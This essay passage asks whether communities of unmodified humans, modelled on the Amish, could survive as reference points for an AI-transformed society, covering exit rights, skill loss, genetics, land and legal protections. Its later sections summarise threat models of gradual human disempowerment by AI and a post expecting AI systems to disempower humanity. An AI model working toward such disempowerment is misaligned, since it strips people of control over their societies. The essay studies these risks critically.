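None of this answers Okin, because the 85 percent figure doesn't distinguish people who are content from people who see no way out. It also counts people at about the age when leaving is easiest. According to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*, a few members leave after baptism, and the rate differs between communities. A woman who joins at 19, marries at 21 and wants to leave at 35 still counts as having stayed. By then she probably has several children, and if her church excommunicates her, the people she grew up with will shun her.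 Figures for men and women at different ages, and for how leavers fare, would be a much better test.

Some people who know the Amish well think the schooling rule is part of the problem. Raley (2011), in *Yoder Revisited*, argues that many Amish and related communities use the ruling to limit the economic and religious mobility of people who grow up in them, and that courts should overturn it. Mennonite World Review's *Dark side to Amish religious freedom?* reports that some Amish people also want to challenge it, including the founders of the Amish Heritage Foundation. They may not be typical, but their complaint is a reason not to treat the retention rate as a measure of satisfaction.

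Anderson also mentions that people who leave tend to stay close to Amish areas. Many presumably keep some old ties and find work with people who value an Amish upbringing. Leaving is much easier for someone who can move a few miles and change a few habits than for someone who has to start again among strangers.

### Leaving for a world of enhanced minds

In *Yoder*, the Court dismissed the worry about people who leave the Amish as speculative because it saw no sign that their reliability and hard work would fail to find "ready markets". That was reasonable in 1972, when a young man who left could milk cows or frame houses for wages. If Gates is right about robots, those markets will be gone, and young people who leave the valley for the city will find their skills of little use there.

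Suppose a 19-year-old woman leaves one of these communities for the city. She reads well and can deliver a calf, but her new colleagues remember everything they hear and consult an AI system before they speak. To keep up she may need an implant, which could change what she cares about and might be hard to remove. So she can't simply try city life and go home if she dislikes it, the way an Amish teenager can. And if the best enhancements work only on embryos, she will never catch up, although her children might.

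Okin's argument is stronger here, because everyone who leaves is in something like the position of the woman with little schooling. To have a real choice, this 19-year-old would need permission to leave, money for several years, somewhere to live, patient teaching, and useful things to do that don't require an implant. She should also be able to return. If the community shut out everyone who had used a chatbot, she might be unable to visit the outside world without leaving for good.

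Having several communities that refuse different things would also let people leave in stages. Someone who wanted AI medicine but not an implant could move to a town that accepted one and refused the other. Leaving the valley might then feel more like what Anderson describes among the Amish than like emigration.

### Staying with a curable disease

Suppose a man in the valley is 40 and has a cancer that city doctors cure with a drug designed by AI. He understands the offer and turns it down. Most people who respect refusal at all will respect this one, even if they try to change his mind. But outsiders should be sure that the refusal is his own. If he would lose his house or his wife's company by accepting, he is under pressure, and calling his refusal "voluntary" hides that. The offer should also stay open until he dies, because people change their minds when they are dying.

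The city also has to be careful of its own motives. When a medical trial shows that a drug clearly works, researchers normally stop the trial and offer the drug to the comparison group. Likewise, nobody may delay a cure for the valley to keep measuring its death rate, even if that rate might be interesting for decades.

A six-year-old with the same cancer should get the drug, whatever the parents believe. The community would still be useful as a reference point, because the child remains unmodified and researchers lose only some information about how children fare without AI medicine. They should never want to get that information by leaving a sick child untreated.

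It is hard to know where to stop. If most city children have excellent memories, a valley child with an ordinary one may start to look neglected, and well-meaning officials could enhance everybody under 18. For health, a standard that doesn't rise with the city's average seems better. It would cover death, serious disability and severe pain, but not an ordinary memory. The skills a person needs to leave can't have a fixed standard, though, because they depend on what life outside requires. The valley's school would therefore have to change as the city did, even if the valley's medicine stayed mostly the same.

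### Conditions for a fair arrangement

A community could serve as a reference point without the city merely using its members if at least these conditions held:

1. Residents know what outsiders hope to gain from them, and researchers ask each adult they study.
2. Residents make their own rules and can repeal them, and outside support doesn't end suddenly when they do.
3. Any adult can accept treatment without losing a home or a livelihood, and children get treatment for conditions that would otherwise kill or disable them.
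4. Every child learns enough about life outside, including how to use AI, to be able to leave, and spends some time there before making any binding promise to stay.
5. People who leave get money, housing and teaching, and may come back.

Consent matters throughout. Valley residents can speak for themselves, so nobody may infer their consent from their behaviour, as governments do with isolated peoples. Any guarantor would also need the power to enforce the conditions against both the city and the valley's own leaders.

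Meeting them would make the valley less useful. A teenager who has spent six months with an AI tutor is no longer a clean comparison. The valley might also shrink. The Amish can lose 15 percent of each generation and still double in about 20 years because they have large families. If valley couples had just enough children to replace themselves and 15 percent of those children left, a population of 5,000 would fall to about 2,600 in four generations. Newcomers might not make up the difference, since Anderson found only 154 people who had joined the Amish in 70 or 80 years. The city could fairly respond by making the valley a better place to live, but not by making it harder to leave.

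## Would an unmodified community stagnate or change?

When 15 percent of each generation leaves the valley, they take some of its skills with them, and those who remain will not live exactly as their great-grandparents did. Critics could object that the valley would stagnate, with its residents missing a century of progress and forgetting some of their own skills. They could also object that it would change and so stop being a fixed reference point.

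The complaint about missed progress is fairly easy to answer. Residents who can repeal their own rules and accept outside treatment miss only the progress they decline, and the Amish have adopted new things at their own pace for generations. A bigger worry is that skills could disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. If the valley's midwives forgot how to deliver a breech baby, for example, they could hardly teach anyone else to do it.

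### How a small group can lose a skill

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how such losses could happen. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies fall short, but a few people end up better than their teacher through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by:

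change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α (alpha) is how far the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill, β (beta) measures how much learners' results vary, and N is the number of learners. Hard skills have a large α. More learners make it likelier that somebody will surpass the teacher, so a skill improves if N is above a threshold and decays if N is below it. If α is three times β, 12 learners are enough for the skill to improve. If α is seven times β, the skill needs about 620 learners, and at nine times about 4,550.

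Suppose the valley has 2,000 gardeners and eight midwives. The gardeners could sustain skills with an α up to about 8.2 times β, but the midwives only up to about 2.7 times. Halving the number of learners lowers this limit by only 0.69β, so emigration from the valley matters less than how few people practise each trade to begin with.

Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers and nets. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there was only one for every fifteen, and bone tools then vanished from the record. Stone tools meanwhile became finer. Both trends fit the model, in which a smaller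 population can still improve its simple skills while it loses the hard ones.

Henrich doubts that the Tasmanians simply didn't need the missing tools. He compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place and fished with nets and baited lines, sewed capes, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

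### The dispute over Tasmania

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for what they did. Learning a skill takes time, so people may drop one when they change how they get food, even if good teachers remain.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) go further and say archaeologists can be sure that the Tasmanians stopped making only one kind of artefact, the bone point, which was made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, shell necklaces and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also mention seaworthy bark canoes, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to pull along as they swam.

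Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that everyone copies the best person available, because children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size made no difference if people copied only their parents. They add that people can make up for a shortage of gifted teachers by practising more. Of the eight studies they considered adequate tests, six found no link between population size and cultural complexity after accounting for other influences.

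In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only some of the time, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. They also objected that four of the six studies that found no link used census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. They left Tasmania to a separate paper and said it mattered little.

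Vaesen and colleagues seem to be right about the bone points, and Tasmania is now too disputed to prove much about the valley. The reply about census figures is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failed test on contact that nobody measured. It may also matter that both studies that found a link looked at food-producing peoples, who resemble the valley's residents more than hunter-gatherers do.

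### What still seems true about size and isolation

Experiments mostly support the idea that larger groups help culture accumulate. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (Derex and Mesoudi, 2020) counts five supporting experiments from four research teams. In one, groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people learned to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the tools deteriorated less often in the larger groups.

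Having more people to learn from can also hinder improvement. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people made paper planes after watching one, two or four earlier participants. Only those who had watched one person improved over time, perhaps because the others had too much to remember. Derex and Mesoudi object that the experiment made participants watch everybody, whereas people outside a laboratory can choose whom to learn from.

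Read and Andersson (2019), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, reject Henrich's explanation but accept that population size matters when a technology needs many people to support it. The valley's main difficulty is probably that it has too few people for such technologies. It might well produce a gifted surgeon every generation and still have nobody who could make anaesthetics.

Skills can also fade because people rarely use them. *Use it or lose it* (2025) models whether Neanderthals could have relied on wildfires to light their campfires. In the simulations, the practice was lost more often than it survived, in large part because people forgot it. Eight midwives who deliver babies every week may keep their ordinary skills better than Henrich's formula implies, but they would need to rehearse for a complication that each of them sees once in ten years.

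Even rare contact with a larger group can greatly increase the number of tools a small group keeps. Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size*, simulated a group of 200 people that invents some tools and loses others. On its own, it settles at about 40 tools. Connected to a group of 400, it has about 135, as many as an isolated group of about 370 would have, even though hundreds of time steps usually pass between migrants. The larger group lacks about 55 of those 135 tools, so the smaller group doesn't become a copy of its neighbour.

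The probabilities in this model are invented, and it doesn't account for whether one tool depends on another. Still, it suggests that the valley could keep its skills without opening up to the city. For example, its midwives could spend a month every few years with midwives in another community that refuses AI. The two communities would become less independent, which would make them less useful as separate control groups, but neither would be learning from the city.

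The city might have a similar problem. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) applies Henrich's reasoning to AI models that train on one another's output, treating fresh data as the equivalent of migrants. If people in the city got most of their knowledge from such models, they might lose skills despite their large population. People who still worked things out for themselves would then be a useful source of fresh data.

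### What 200 founders pass on

Isolation also has biological effects. When a few people found a population, their descendants inherit whatever rare genetic variants the founders happened to carry, which biologists call a founder effect. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Amish descend from about 200 people. Everyone has two copies of most genes, so if one founder had a single copy of a variant, it started at a frequency of about 1 in 400, however rare it was elsewhere. It could then become more common by chance.

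In the 1960s the geneticist Victor McKusick studied Ellis–van Creveld syndrome among the Amish of Lancaster County. People with the syndrome have short limbs, extra fingers and often heart defects. It appears only in people who inherit a particular gene variant from both parents, and McKusick traced the variant to one couple who had arrived in 1744. Geneticists have estimated that roughly one in eight Lancaster Amish carries it. If carriers married at random, both partners would be carriers in one couple in 64, and a quarter of those couples' children would have the syndrome. That would be about one birth in 250, compared with fewer than one in 50,000 in most populations.

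Population growth doesn't dilute such a variant, because the founders' descendants pass it on along with the rest of their genes. Marrying outsiders would dilute it, but very few outsiders join the Amish. A founder effect could also mislead researchers studying the valley. If several founders carried variants that made depression more likely, researchers might attribute the extra depression to life without AI.

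Nobody knows how few people could last indefinitely in isolation. Conservation biologists define a minimum viable population as the smallest one with a given chance of surviving for a given time, such as 95 percent over a century, so the number depends on the chance, period and dangers they choose. A common rule of thumb is 50 individuals to limit inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long run. Some biologists would double both figures. The rule comes largely from work on animals, and it refers to the "effective" population, which is usually well below the headcount because some individuals have no offspring and others have many.

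Inbreeding rises by roughly 1/(2Nₑ) in each generation, where Nₑ is the effective population. If a community of 500 had an effective population of 150 and nobody married outsiders, its members would be as inbred as the children of first cousins after about 20 generations, or some 500 years. A few marriages with other communities in each generation would prevent most of this increase.

Genetic problems in a small unmodified community would be slow to develop and manageable. The community is more likely to fail because of an epidemic or a run of bad harvests, which genetic rules don't cover. The Amish show that 200 founders can be enough, but they had neighbours and doctors, and groups of that size that died out left no descendants to study.

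### What if they grow?

The Amish are in no danger of dying out. Elizabethtown College's Young Center, which studies them, estimates that there were 421,200 in June 2026 and that their number doubles about every 20 years. The college's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) gives 177,910 for 2000 and 410,955 for 2025, which means doubling in just under 21 years. But in the year to June 2026 the population grew by only 10,245, or 2.5 percent, a rate at which doubling takes about 28 years. One year's estimate may be off, though growth was also 2.5 percent the year before.

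The difference matters a great deal over a century or two. Starting from 400,000 people:

| Doubling time | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 12.8 million | 410 million |
| 28 years | 4.8 million | 57 million |
| 40 years | 2.3 million | 12.8 million |

In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson argues that fertility has fallen for centuries as societies grew richer and mass media spread the norms of a world elite that admires careers more than parenthood. He concludes that groups that have many children and keep them from joining the majority will make up a growing share of humanity. A group needs both traits, because if its young people leave, its high fertility adds to the majority instead.

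Hanson adds an economic argument in *Bow To Our Future Overlords*. Once world population falls, the economy shrinks and innovation nearly stops, so refusing new technology no longer puts the Amish at much of a disadvantage. On this view, the majority's way of life is the one that needs preserving, so Hanson advises people who value something in today's civilisation to work out which parts of it the Amish might actually want, and to make those parts simpler and smaller in scale. He also worries that the majority, while it is still powerful, might force such groups to conform, which would lower their fertility too.

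Hanson makes an exception if people achieve full AGI or end ageing first. A transformed future might well include one or both, and robots could then keep the economy growing with fewer people. But a group that doubled every 20 years would still gain votes and need more land.

Such a group's growth depends on how many children each couple has and how many of those children stay. With five children per couple and 85 percent staying, 4.25 people replace every two. If 60 percent left, only two would remain and growth would stop. *I don't think the Amish are the future of America*, a blog post answering Hanson, attributes this kind of fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. That explanation is too simple, since birth rates have fallen in many poorly educated populations, but schooling probably matters. If every valley girl learned enough to make a living in the city, as a fair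 arrangement would require, the valley would probably grow more slowly than the Amish have.

Land would run out long before the Amish reached 410 million. If every family of seven farmed 50 acres, a population of 12.8 million would need about 91 million acres, roughly a tenth of American farmland, and 410 million would need more land than the whole country has. A reader of Hanson's post objected that insular rural groups can't keep growing this way and must either have fewer children or move to cities, where they would meet the mainstream culture.

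Many Amish have left farming for workshops and construction crews, and others buy cheaper land elsewhere. The Amish founded 43 settlements in the year to June 2026, and more than half of all their settlements consist of a single church district. Some settlements began as a way to end a quarrel. This splitting suits the reference-point proposal quite well, because it produces many small communities with somewhat different rules.

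A valley with a fixed boundary couldn't split in this way. If its 5,000 residents doubled every 20 years, they would number 160,000 after a century, and most would have to live somewhere else or in some other way. Anyone promising the community land would have to specify what happens then.

Growth isn't evidence of good judgement either. In *Cultural Rationality*, Hanson suggests that someone who expects these groups to "win" might respect them as people respect a culture that has conquered them. That may be prudent, but a higher birth rate in the valley wouldn't make its views on jealousy more likely to be right.

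### Does limiting contact keep values intact?

If contact with the city changes what people care about, the valley might try to protect its values by limiting that contact. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) study a related model that includes a right to refuse to deal with others, though it concerns people who act through AI agents, not communities that refuse AI.

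In Ao and Wu's model, people meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. In their example, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that person gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who value cooperation for its own sake but cooperate only when they expect the same in return. Nobody can tell which type another person is, so everyone defects unless at least half the population are conditional cooperators.

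If people can act through a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and others can see that they are using it, cooperation becomes possible once more than one in six people are conditional cooperators. This is because some conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI and others cooperate in response. Selfish people keep an unrestricted AI and exploit the cooperators. When 30 percent of people are conditional cooperators, those cooperators earn about 1.1 on average and selfish people earn about 1.6. Ao and Wu assume that the type that earns more becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one in six, at which point nobody wants the moral AI any more.

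A right to refuse can stop this decline. If everyone uses the moral AI and would turn away anyone who didn't, selfish people have to use it too, and both types earn 3. This is one of several equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently, and in others selfish people still earn more. For example, if walking away is worth 0.5 to each person, such equilibria exist even when conditional cooperators make up between one in twelve and one in six of the population, a range in which they would have been safe from decline without the right to refuse. Conditional cooperators don't earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium, so the right to refuse can at best keep their share from falling.

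Refusal works in the good equilibrium because people are worse off when they are turned away. That could be true inside the valley, where someone who cheats a neighbour may get no help with the harvest. Amish shunning relies on much the same threat. But city people who couldn't trade with 5,000 villagers would hardly notice. The rule also works only if people can see who is keeping it, which the Amish have found difficult with smartphones.

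Even an isolated community's values would change. If its more adventurous children kept leaving, it would become more cautious without anyone changing their mind. Conformity would narrow the range of opinion further because, as *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* points out, people copy rare views at a rate below those views' share of the population. Members who never saw the transformed society might also forget why their rules existed. The Amish man who told Wetmore to look at what cars had done to society could say so because he lived next to people who drove them.

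### Fixed, or only independent?

The valley can change and still be a useful comparison. Suppose 20 percent of people in both places are lonely before AI arrives, and thirty years later the share is 30 percent in the city and 24 percent in the valley. If loneliness in the city would have risen by the same four points without AI, then AI accounts for the other six points of the city's increase. If the valley had not changed at all, it would still be at 20 percent, and researchers would wrongly attribute all ten points to AI. They need a community that goes through the same droughts, epidemics and recessions as everyone else and responds to them without AI.

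Much the same is true of the valley's other uses. Its farmers are worth learning from only if they have kept up with new pests and a different climate. Its people can change their minds about marriage and still give useful testimony about jealousy if they can still feel it. An archive will preserve things that must stay fixed, such as a genome or a record of what people believed in 2026, better than any community.

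The valley's changes do need to have causes other than the transformation. Residents who came to accept divorce after twenty years of argument among themselves would still be a good comparison for a city where couples ask an AI whether to separate. They would be a worse one if they had accepted it because their teenagers had been watching dramas that AI wrote for the city. When a rule changes, researchers could ask residents why, though people don't always know where their ideas come from.

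Independence also makes comparison harder, because after two centuries the valley might differ from the city in so many ways that nobody could tell which differences were due to AI. Researchers would do better to compare how much each place changes from one decade to the next, and to compare several communities with one another. If ten communities had developed differently but people in all of them still grieved for about a year after a death, while people in the city had stopped after a month, researchers would have good reason to suspect that the transformation had shortened grief.

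## What would AI governance have to guarantee?

A community of unmodified humans that changes at its own pace can still be a useful reference point for a transformed society, provided it survives. The Amish have survived partly because outsiders buy what they make, because they can vote and go to court, and because most of their neighbours tolerate them. AI could weaken all of these supports even if nobody wished such communities harm.

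### How today's supports could weaken

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over their own societies without any AI system seizing power. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another reason is that economies and governments can't run without human work, so whoever is in charge has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than votes do, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

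About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour. If AI did most of the work, that money would no longer go to workers, and AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy even while the economy boomed. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens were productive or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders today, but automated forces might not.

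Tolerance could weaken too. Once AI handles most public discussion and entertainment, staying out means giving up more each year. Eventually, some parts of life may be closed to anyone without AI, much as people now need a lawyer to deal with a court.

These losses make one another worse. If a government replaced lost wages with payments, for example, it would gain power over everyone who depended on those payments. This is a problem for the valley, because payments are the obvious way to replace its lost income.

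One reply to the paper is that people will have their own AI systems. A system that faithfully served its user could explain new laws, bargain with companies and warn of any loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues think people could still lose influence while every system followed its instructions, because organisations that kept people involved would lose out to those that didn't. Even if these systems protected most people, they wouldn't help the valley's residents, who have chosen to live without them.

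Another reply is that people can keep their rights after the economy stops needing them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them, and Norway remained a democracy after it grew rich on oil. But Norway had strong institutions before it found the oil, and pensioners cast many votes, which a community of five thousand people in a valley could not.

The Amish have never had much leverage of this kind. They have kept their way of life largely because judges and legislators chose to protect it, so their safety depends on the majority keeping control of its courts and legislatures. If people in the city lost that control, the valley would probably lose its protection soon afterwards.

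Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They would start by measuring how much influence people still have, but point out that there is often nothing outside the system to compare it with. A community like the valley might provide that comparison. If parents there could still get a school to change by complaining, and parents in the city no longer could, that would suggest the city's parents had lost influence.

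### Land and supplies that nobody can buy out

Suppose a company that builds data centres offers every family in the valley ten times what its farm is worth. Once a third of them have sold, the school is losing teachers and the doctor is thinking of leaving, so families who would have preferred to stay sell too. Most residents may end up with something they didn't want, even though every sale was voluntary.

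A trust that owned the land and leased it to residents could prevent this. The residents should still be able to dissolve the trust, perhaps by a large majority in two votes several years apart, because otherwise people long dead would be deciding for them.

Taxes can do the same damage as a buyer. Suppose the valley has 20,000 acres worth $8,000 each and pays a land tax of 1 percent, or $320 a year for each of its 5,000 residents. If demand from AI companies pushed the price to $200,000 an acre, the tax would rise to $8,000 each, which people who sold vegetables could not pay. The guarantee would have to require that the land be taxed as farmland, whatever a data centre would pay for it. It would also have to limit compulsory purchase, because a government may want what lies under the ground, as happened with Ecuador's protected forest.

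The money should come as a fund that the community owns, because a government can cut an annual grant whenever it is short of cash or in conflict with the residents. Paying each of 5,000 people $10,000 a year costs $50 million. At a real return of 3 percent, that takes a fund of about $1.7 billion, or a one-time contribution of $33 from each person in a country of fifty million. A government could still seize the fund, but that would be more conspicuous than trimming a budget. The fund would also have to invest in the outside economy, so the community would live partly on the profits of AI. The payment per person would halve if the community's population doubled.

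Money won't help the residents if nobody makes what they need. Kulveit and colleagues warn that markets might stop producing some goods for humans when other customers pay more. For the valley, these could be hand tools, simple pumps or an old medicine that only the valley's doctor still prescribes. Somebody would have to keep a small factory running or hold large stocks of these goods.

### A way to deal with the state on paper

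In 2022 Mille Lacs County, Minnesota, put its building-permit applications entirely online. The county has two Old Order Amish congregations, whose religion keeps them off the internet. According to First Liberty, a legal organisation that represents both congregations, the county refused for several months to make any exception, then brought back paper forms but charged $50 for each, a fee that almost nobody except the Amish pays. Many Amish had meanwhile built without permits. First Liberty and its partners, including a Harvard Law School clinic, sent the county a letter describing dozens of alleged violations and criminal cases, outstanding arrest warrants and at least one jailing. They credit a state legislator with getting the paper forms restored.

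Nearly all of this comes from one side's lawyers. The county has said very little about its side. According to Hallowell (2026) in *First Liberty*, the county told CBN News that its lawyers could not comment on ongoing cases.

The lawyers' accounts also leave some doubt about what the online form caused. In their press release, they say the county jailed a man for "simply building and living in his home", but in their letter they attribute a jailing to fines and court dates that somebody couldn't keep up with. One of the lawyers, Ryan Gardner, said the man had lived in the house for about five years before the county cited him. Depending on the date of the citation, he may have built it before 2022, in which case the missing paper form wasn't why he had no permit. The county reasonably wants houses to be safe, but the Amish reject modern requirements it wants their houses to meet, and no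 form will settle that disagreement.

Refusing paper applications is much harder to defend. The *Permits* page for neighboring Morrison County says residents can apply by post, in person or online, so a paper route is evidently affordable. The $50 fee might reflect the real cost of typing in a form, but a government that creates that cost by changing its own system should pay it.

The change in Mille Lacs looks like an ordinary office upgrade, and the county may have made it without thinking about the Amish. A transformed government could also shut out the valley unintentionally, by accepting applications only from AI agents. A guarantee against this would need to include a human official with the power to decide, because a paper form is of little use if a clerk just scans it into an AI system that misinterprets it.

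Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could draft laws so complex that nobody could follow them unaided. One solution would be to give legal force to a short version in plain language. A resident who followed it could not be punished for breaking a rule that appears only in the full text.

A higher authority can sometimes correct a local one. WPR's *State Rules Amish Can Build A Home Without A Smoke Detector* describes how Wisconsin overruled Eau Claire County and let an Amish man build without smoke detectors or indoor plumbing, under a new religious waiver. Anyone protecting the valley would need similar power over local officials. But smoke detectors also protect children, who didn't ask for the waiver, so this exemption is much harder to justify than excusing people from using a website.

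### Freedom from AI persuasion

A company that wanted the valley's land could have an AI system work out what each resident worried about, then write letters or coach a salesman to play on those worries. A well-meaning health ministry could use the same methods. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to find weaknesses in human psychology faster than advertisers have, and societies take time to develop what they call cultural "antibodies". People in the valley would have had almost no practice resisting this kind of persuasion, while people in the city would have had decades.

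The guarantee could forbid anyone to use AI to influence residents over whether to leave, sell land or accept treatment. But residents would still need information, since a man who has never heard of a cancer drug can't have refused it. People could deliver this information in person, using a text that the valley's representatives and the city's doctors had agreed on. A delay before any binding answer would also help, because someone who wants to sell in spring and still wants to in autumn has probably made up her own mind.

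AI governance should aim to stop deliberate campaigns to sway these communities, not to keep out every idea influenced by AI. No rule could stop a woman from telling her sister what a chatbot told her, and it would be oppressive to try. People who visit the city would also bring ideas home.

### Protection from pollution, weapons and disease

Outsiders could also destroy the valley's community without meaning to. A factory upstream might poison the river with a chemical that residents have no instruments to detect, or a visitor might bring in an engineered virus. The residents' refusal of AI doesn't oblige outsiders to let this happen. The guarantor could monitor air and water at the boundary, offer vaccines, and keep automated weapons away. The residents would then rely on AI for safety, though not for thinking or deciding.

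A community can also harm outsiders, as one allegedly did in Fillmore County, elsewhere in Minnesota. For years the Swartzentruber Amish, one of the strictest Amish groups, had piped their used washing water onto the ground. In 2013 the county began requiring septic systems for this "gray water". Its special standard for the Amish still required a tank of at least 1,000 gallons, on the assumption that each household used 100 gallons a day. The Amish said their religion forbade such systems and offered to filter the water through basins of wood chips, as some other states allow.

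The government had a serious case. KARE 11's *Explained* reports testimony from Sara Heger, a wastewater researcher, that gray water carries faecal matter, bacteria and viruses. The county also sits on cracked limestone, which lets wastewater reach wells quickly. The state pollution agency took action against 23 families, threatening them with fines and the loss of their homes. Four members of the Amish community sued in 2017 and lost, then lost again on appeal. In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court told the Minnesota courts to reconsider. The Amish lost once more before the state's Court of Appeals sided with them in July 2023.

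*Mast v. County of Fillmore* (Bratvold, 2023) explains that a federal law on land use and religion requires a government to show a compelling need to enforce a rule against the particular people whose religion it burdens, not just a good general reason for having the rule. Religion Clause's *County Did Not Show Compelling Interest* (2023) quotes the judges' complaint that the trial court had relied on speculation about the contents and volume of Amish gray water.

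The ruling shows only that the government hadn't proved the water harmful, not that it was harmless. Measuring what came out of those particular pipes might have settled the matter years earlier. The court's test seems about right as a standard for the valley. Outsiders who want to change how residents live should have to show that these residents are doing harm and that no milder remedy would work.

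But the Amish won because their objection was religious. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in 2021 that nobody should have to "choose between their farms and their faith", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court sides with Amish*. Neither *Yoder* nor this law would help people who refuse AI because they like making their own decisions. The guarantee would have to protect people who refuse AI, whatever their reason.

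### Equal standing beside enhanced people

Today the law gives one vote each to a brilliant mathematician and a man who can't read. People in the city might come to doubt that the unmodified people in the valley should have an equal vote with them.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement would give anyone a higher moral status. On Buchanan's view, someone is a person if they reach a threshold, roughly the ability to act on reasons and be answerable for what they do, and exceeding that threshold doesn't make them more of a person.

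Thomas Douglas, another philosopher, argued in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013) that this reply fails. Most people think that scientists may kill a mouse to save human lives but may not kill a human, and they usually justify this by the difference in mental capacities. If that difference matters so much, a large enough increase in human capacities might matter too. Enhanced people might then be allowed to harm ordinary humans in ways that humans may not harm one another. Douglas suggests that this need not make things worse overall, because enhanced people would gain protection from harm as others lost it. Even if he is right, the people in the valley would be among those who lost protection.

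Lawmakers can guarantee equal rights without settling this dispute. If enhanced people decided that they mattered more, they would be judging their own case, and unmodified people could not check their reasoning.

A more likely failure is that officials would gradually come to treat residents as children. Doctors already ask whether a patient understands a treatment well enough to refuse it. If the required understanding rose with the city's average, every patient in the valley might fail the test, and their refusals would be invalid. Residents could likewise be judged unfit to be parents, witnesses or jurors. The law should therefore fix these standards at a level an ordinary unmodified adult can meet.

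### A way out and a way in

A right to leave is of little use without money, for the reasons Okin gave. That money should be kept separate from the community's own fund, so that people who leave don't impoverish those who stay.

Supporting people who leave would usually cost little. A stable population of 5,000 has about 67 births a year, so if 15 percent of each generation leaves, about ten people go each year. Giving each of them $50,000 a year for four years would cost about $2 million annually. But if 500 young adults left together after a bad harvest, the cost would be $100 million. The guarantee would matter most in a case like that, so the fund has to be large enough to cover it.

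People also need a way in, or the valley's population will shrink. Newcomers from the city may have implants that doctors must switch off or remove, and they may take years to learn to manage without AI. Residents could reasonably ask for a trial period and limit how many people arrive each year, since they should not have to accept so many that the valley's way of life changes.

### What existing AI law offers

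The main AI laws in force in 2025 and 2026 deal mostly with how companies build AI and use it on people. They offer less to people who want to avoid AI entirely.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the guarantee needed on persuasion. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't give anyone a general right to be served without AI. With some exceptions, the EU's older data-protection law lets people object to important decisions made entirely by computer and ask for a human to intervene. That is useful, though the human may also consult an AI system.

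California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, which gives the valley the same protection as everyone else.

In 2023, voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to digital integrity to their constitution, including a right to an offline life. This right belongs to individuals, so a community would still need land, money and somebody to defend it. But it covers people who refuse digital technology for any reason, which American religious-freedom law does not.

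### A galaxy without AI

In the 2026 LessWrong post *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, kh makes a much larger request. kh asks anyone who might let AI systems build ever more capable successors, a runaway process some people call "fooming", to ensure that everyone now alive can choose to live in a galaxy where AGI is banned for ever, except for whatever AI is needed to enforce the ban.

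People who chose this option would wake on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with its institutions adjusted to work without those who had stayed behind. The rest of the universe could not affect them, and they probably couldn't observe it. AI should influence people's thinking as little as possible before they are asked to choose. Ideally, each person would be asked as they were before AGI existed.

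Asking for a whole galaxy is less extravagant than it sounds, because kh estimates that there are about 10 reachable galaxies for each person alive. If everyone controlled just a thousandth of an equal share, each would have a hundredth of a galaxy, and 100 people could claim one together. The estimate may be high, since the philosopher Toby Ord has put the number of galaxies that humanity could ever affect at about 20 billion, or roughly two and a half per person. Claiming a galaxy would then take 400 people, which hardly changes the argument.

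kh has strong doubts about whether any of this will happen. The post puts the chance of people actually receiving such shares below 1 percent, because kh expects AI companies to create systems that disempower humanity. Nor does kh think that aiming for the galaxy would much improve the odds. Its main use is as a test. Someone who believes that a self-improving AI would treat humanity well should be able to believe that it would keep one precise promise for trillions of years, and kh hopes that thinking this through will put people off.

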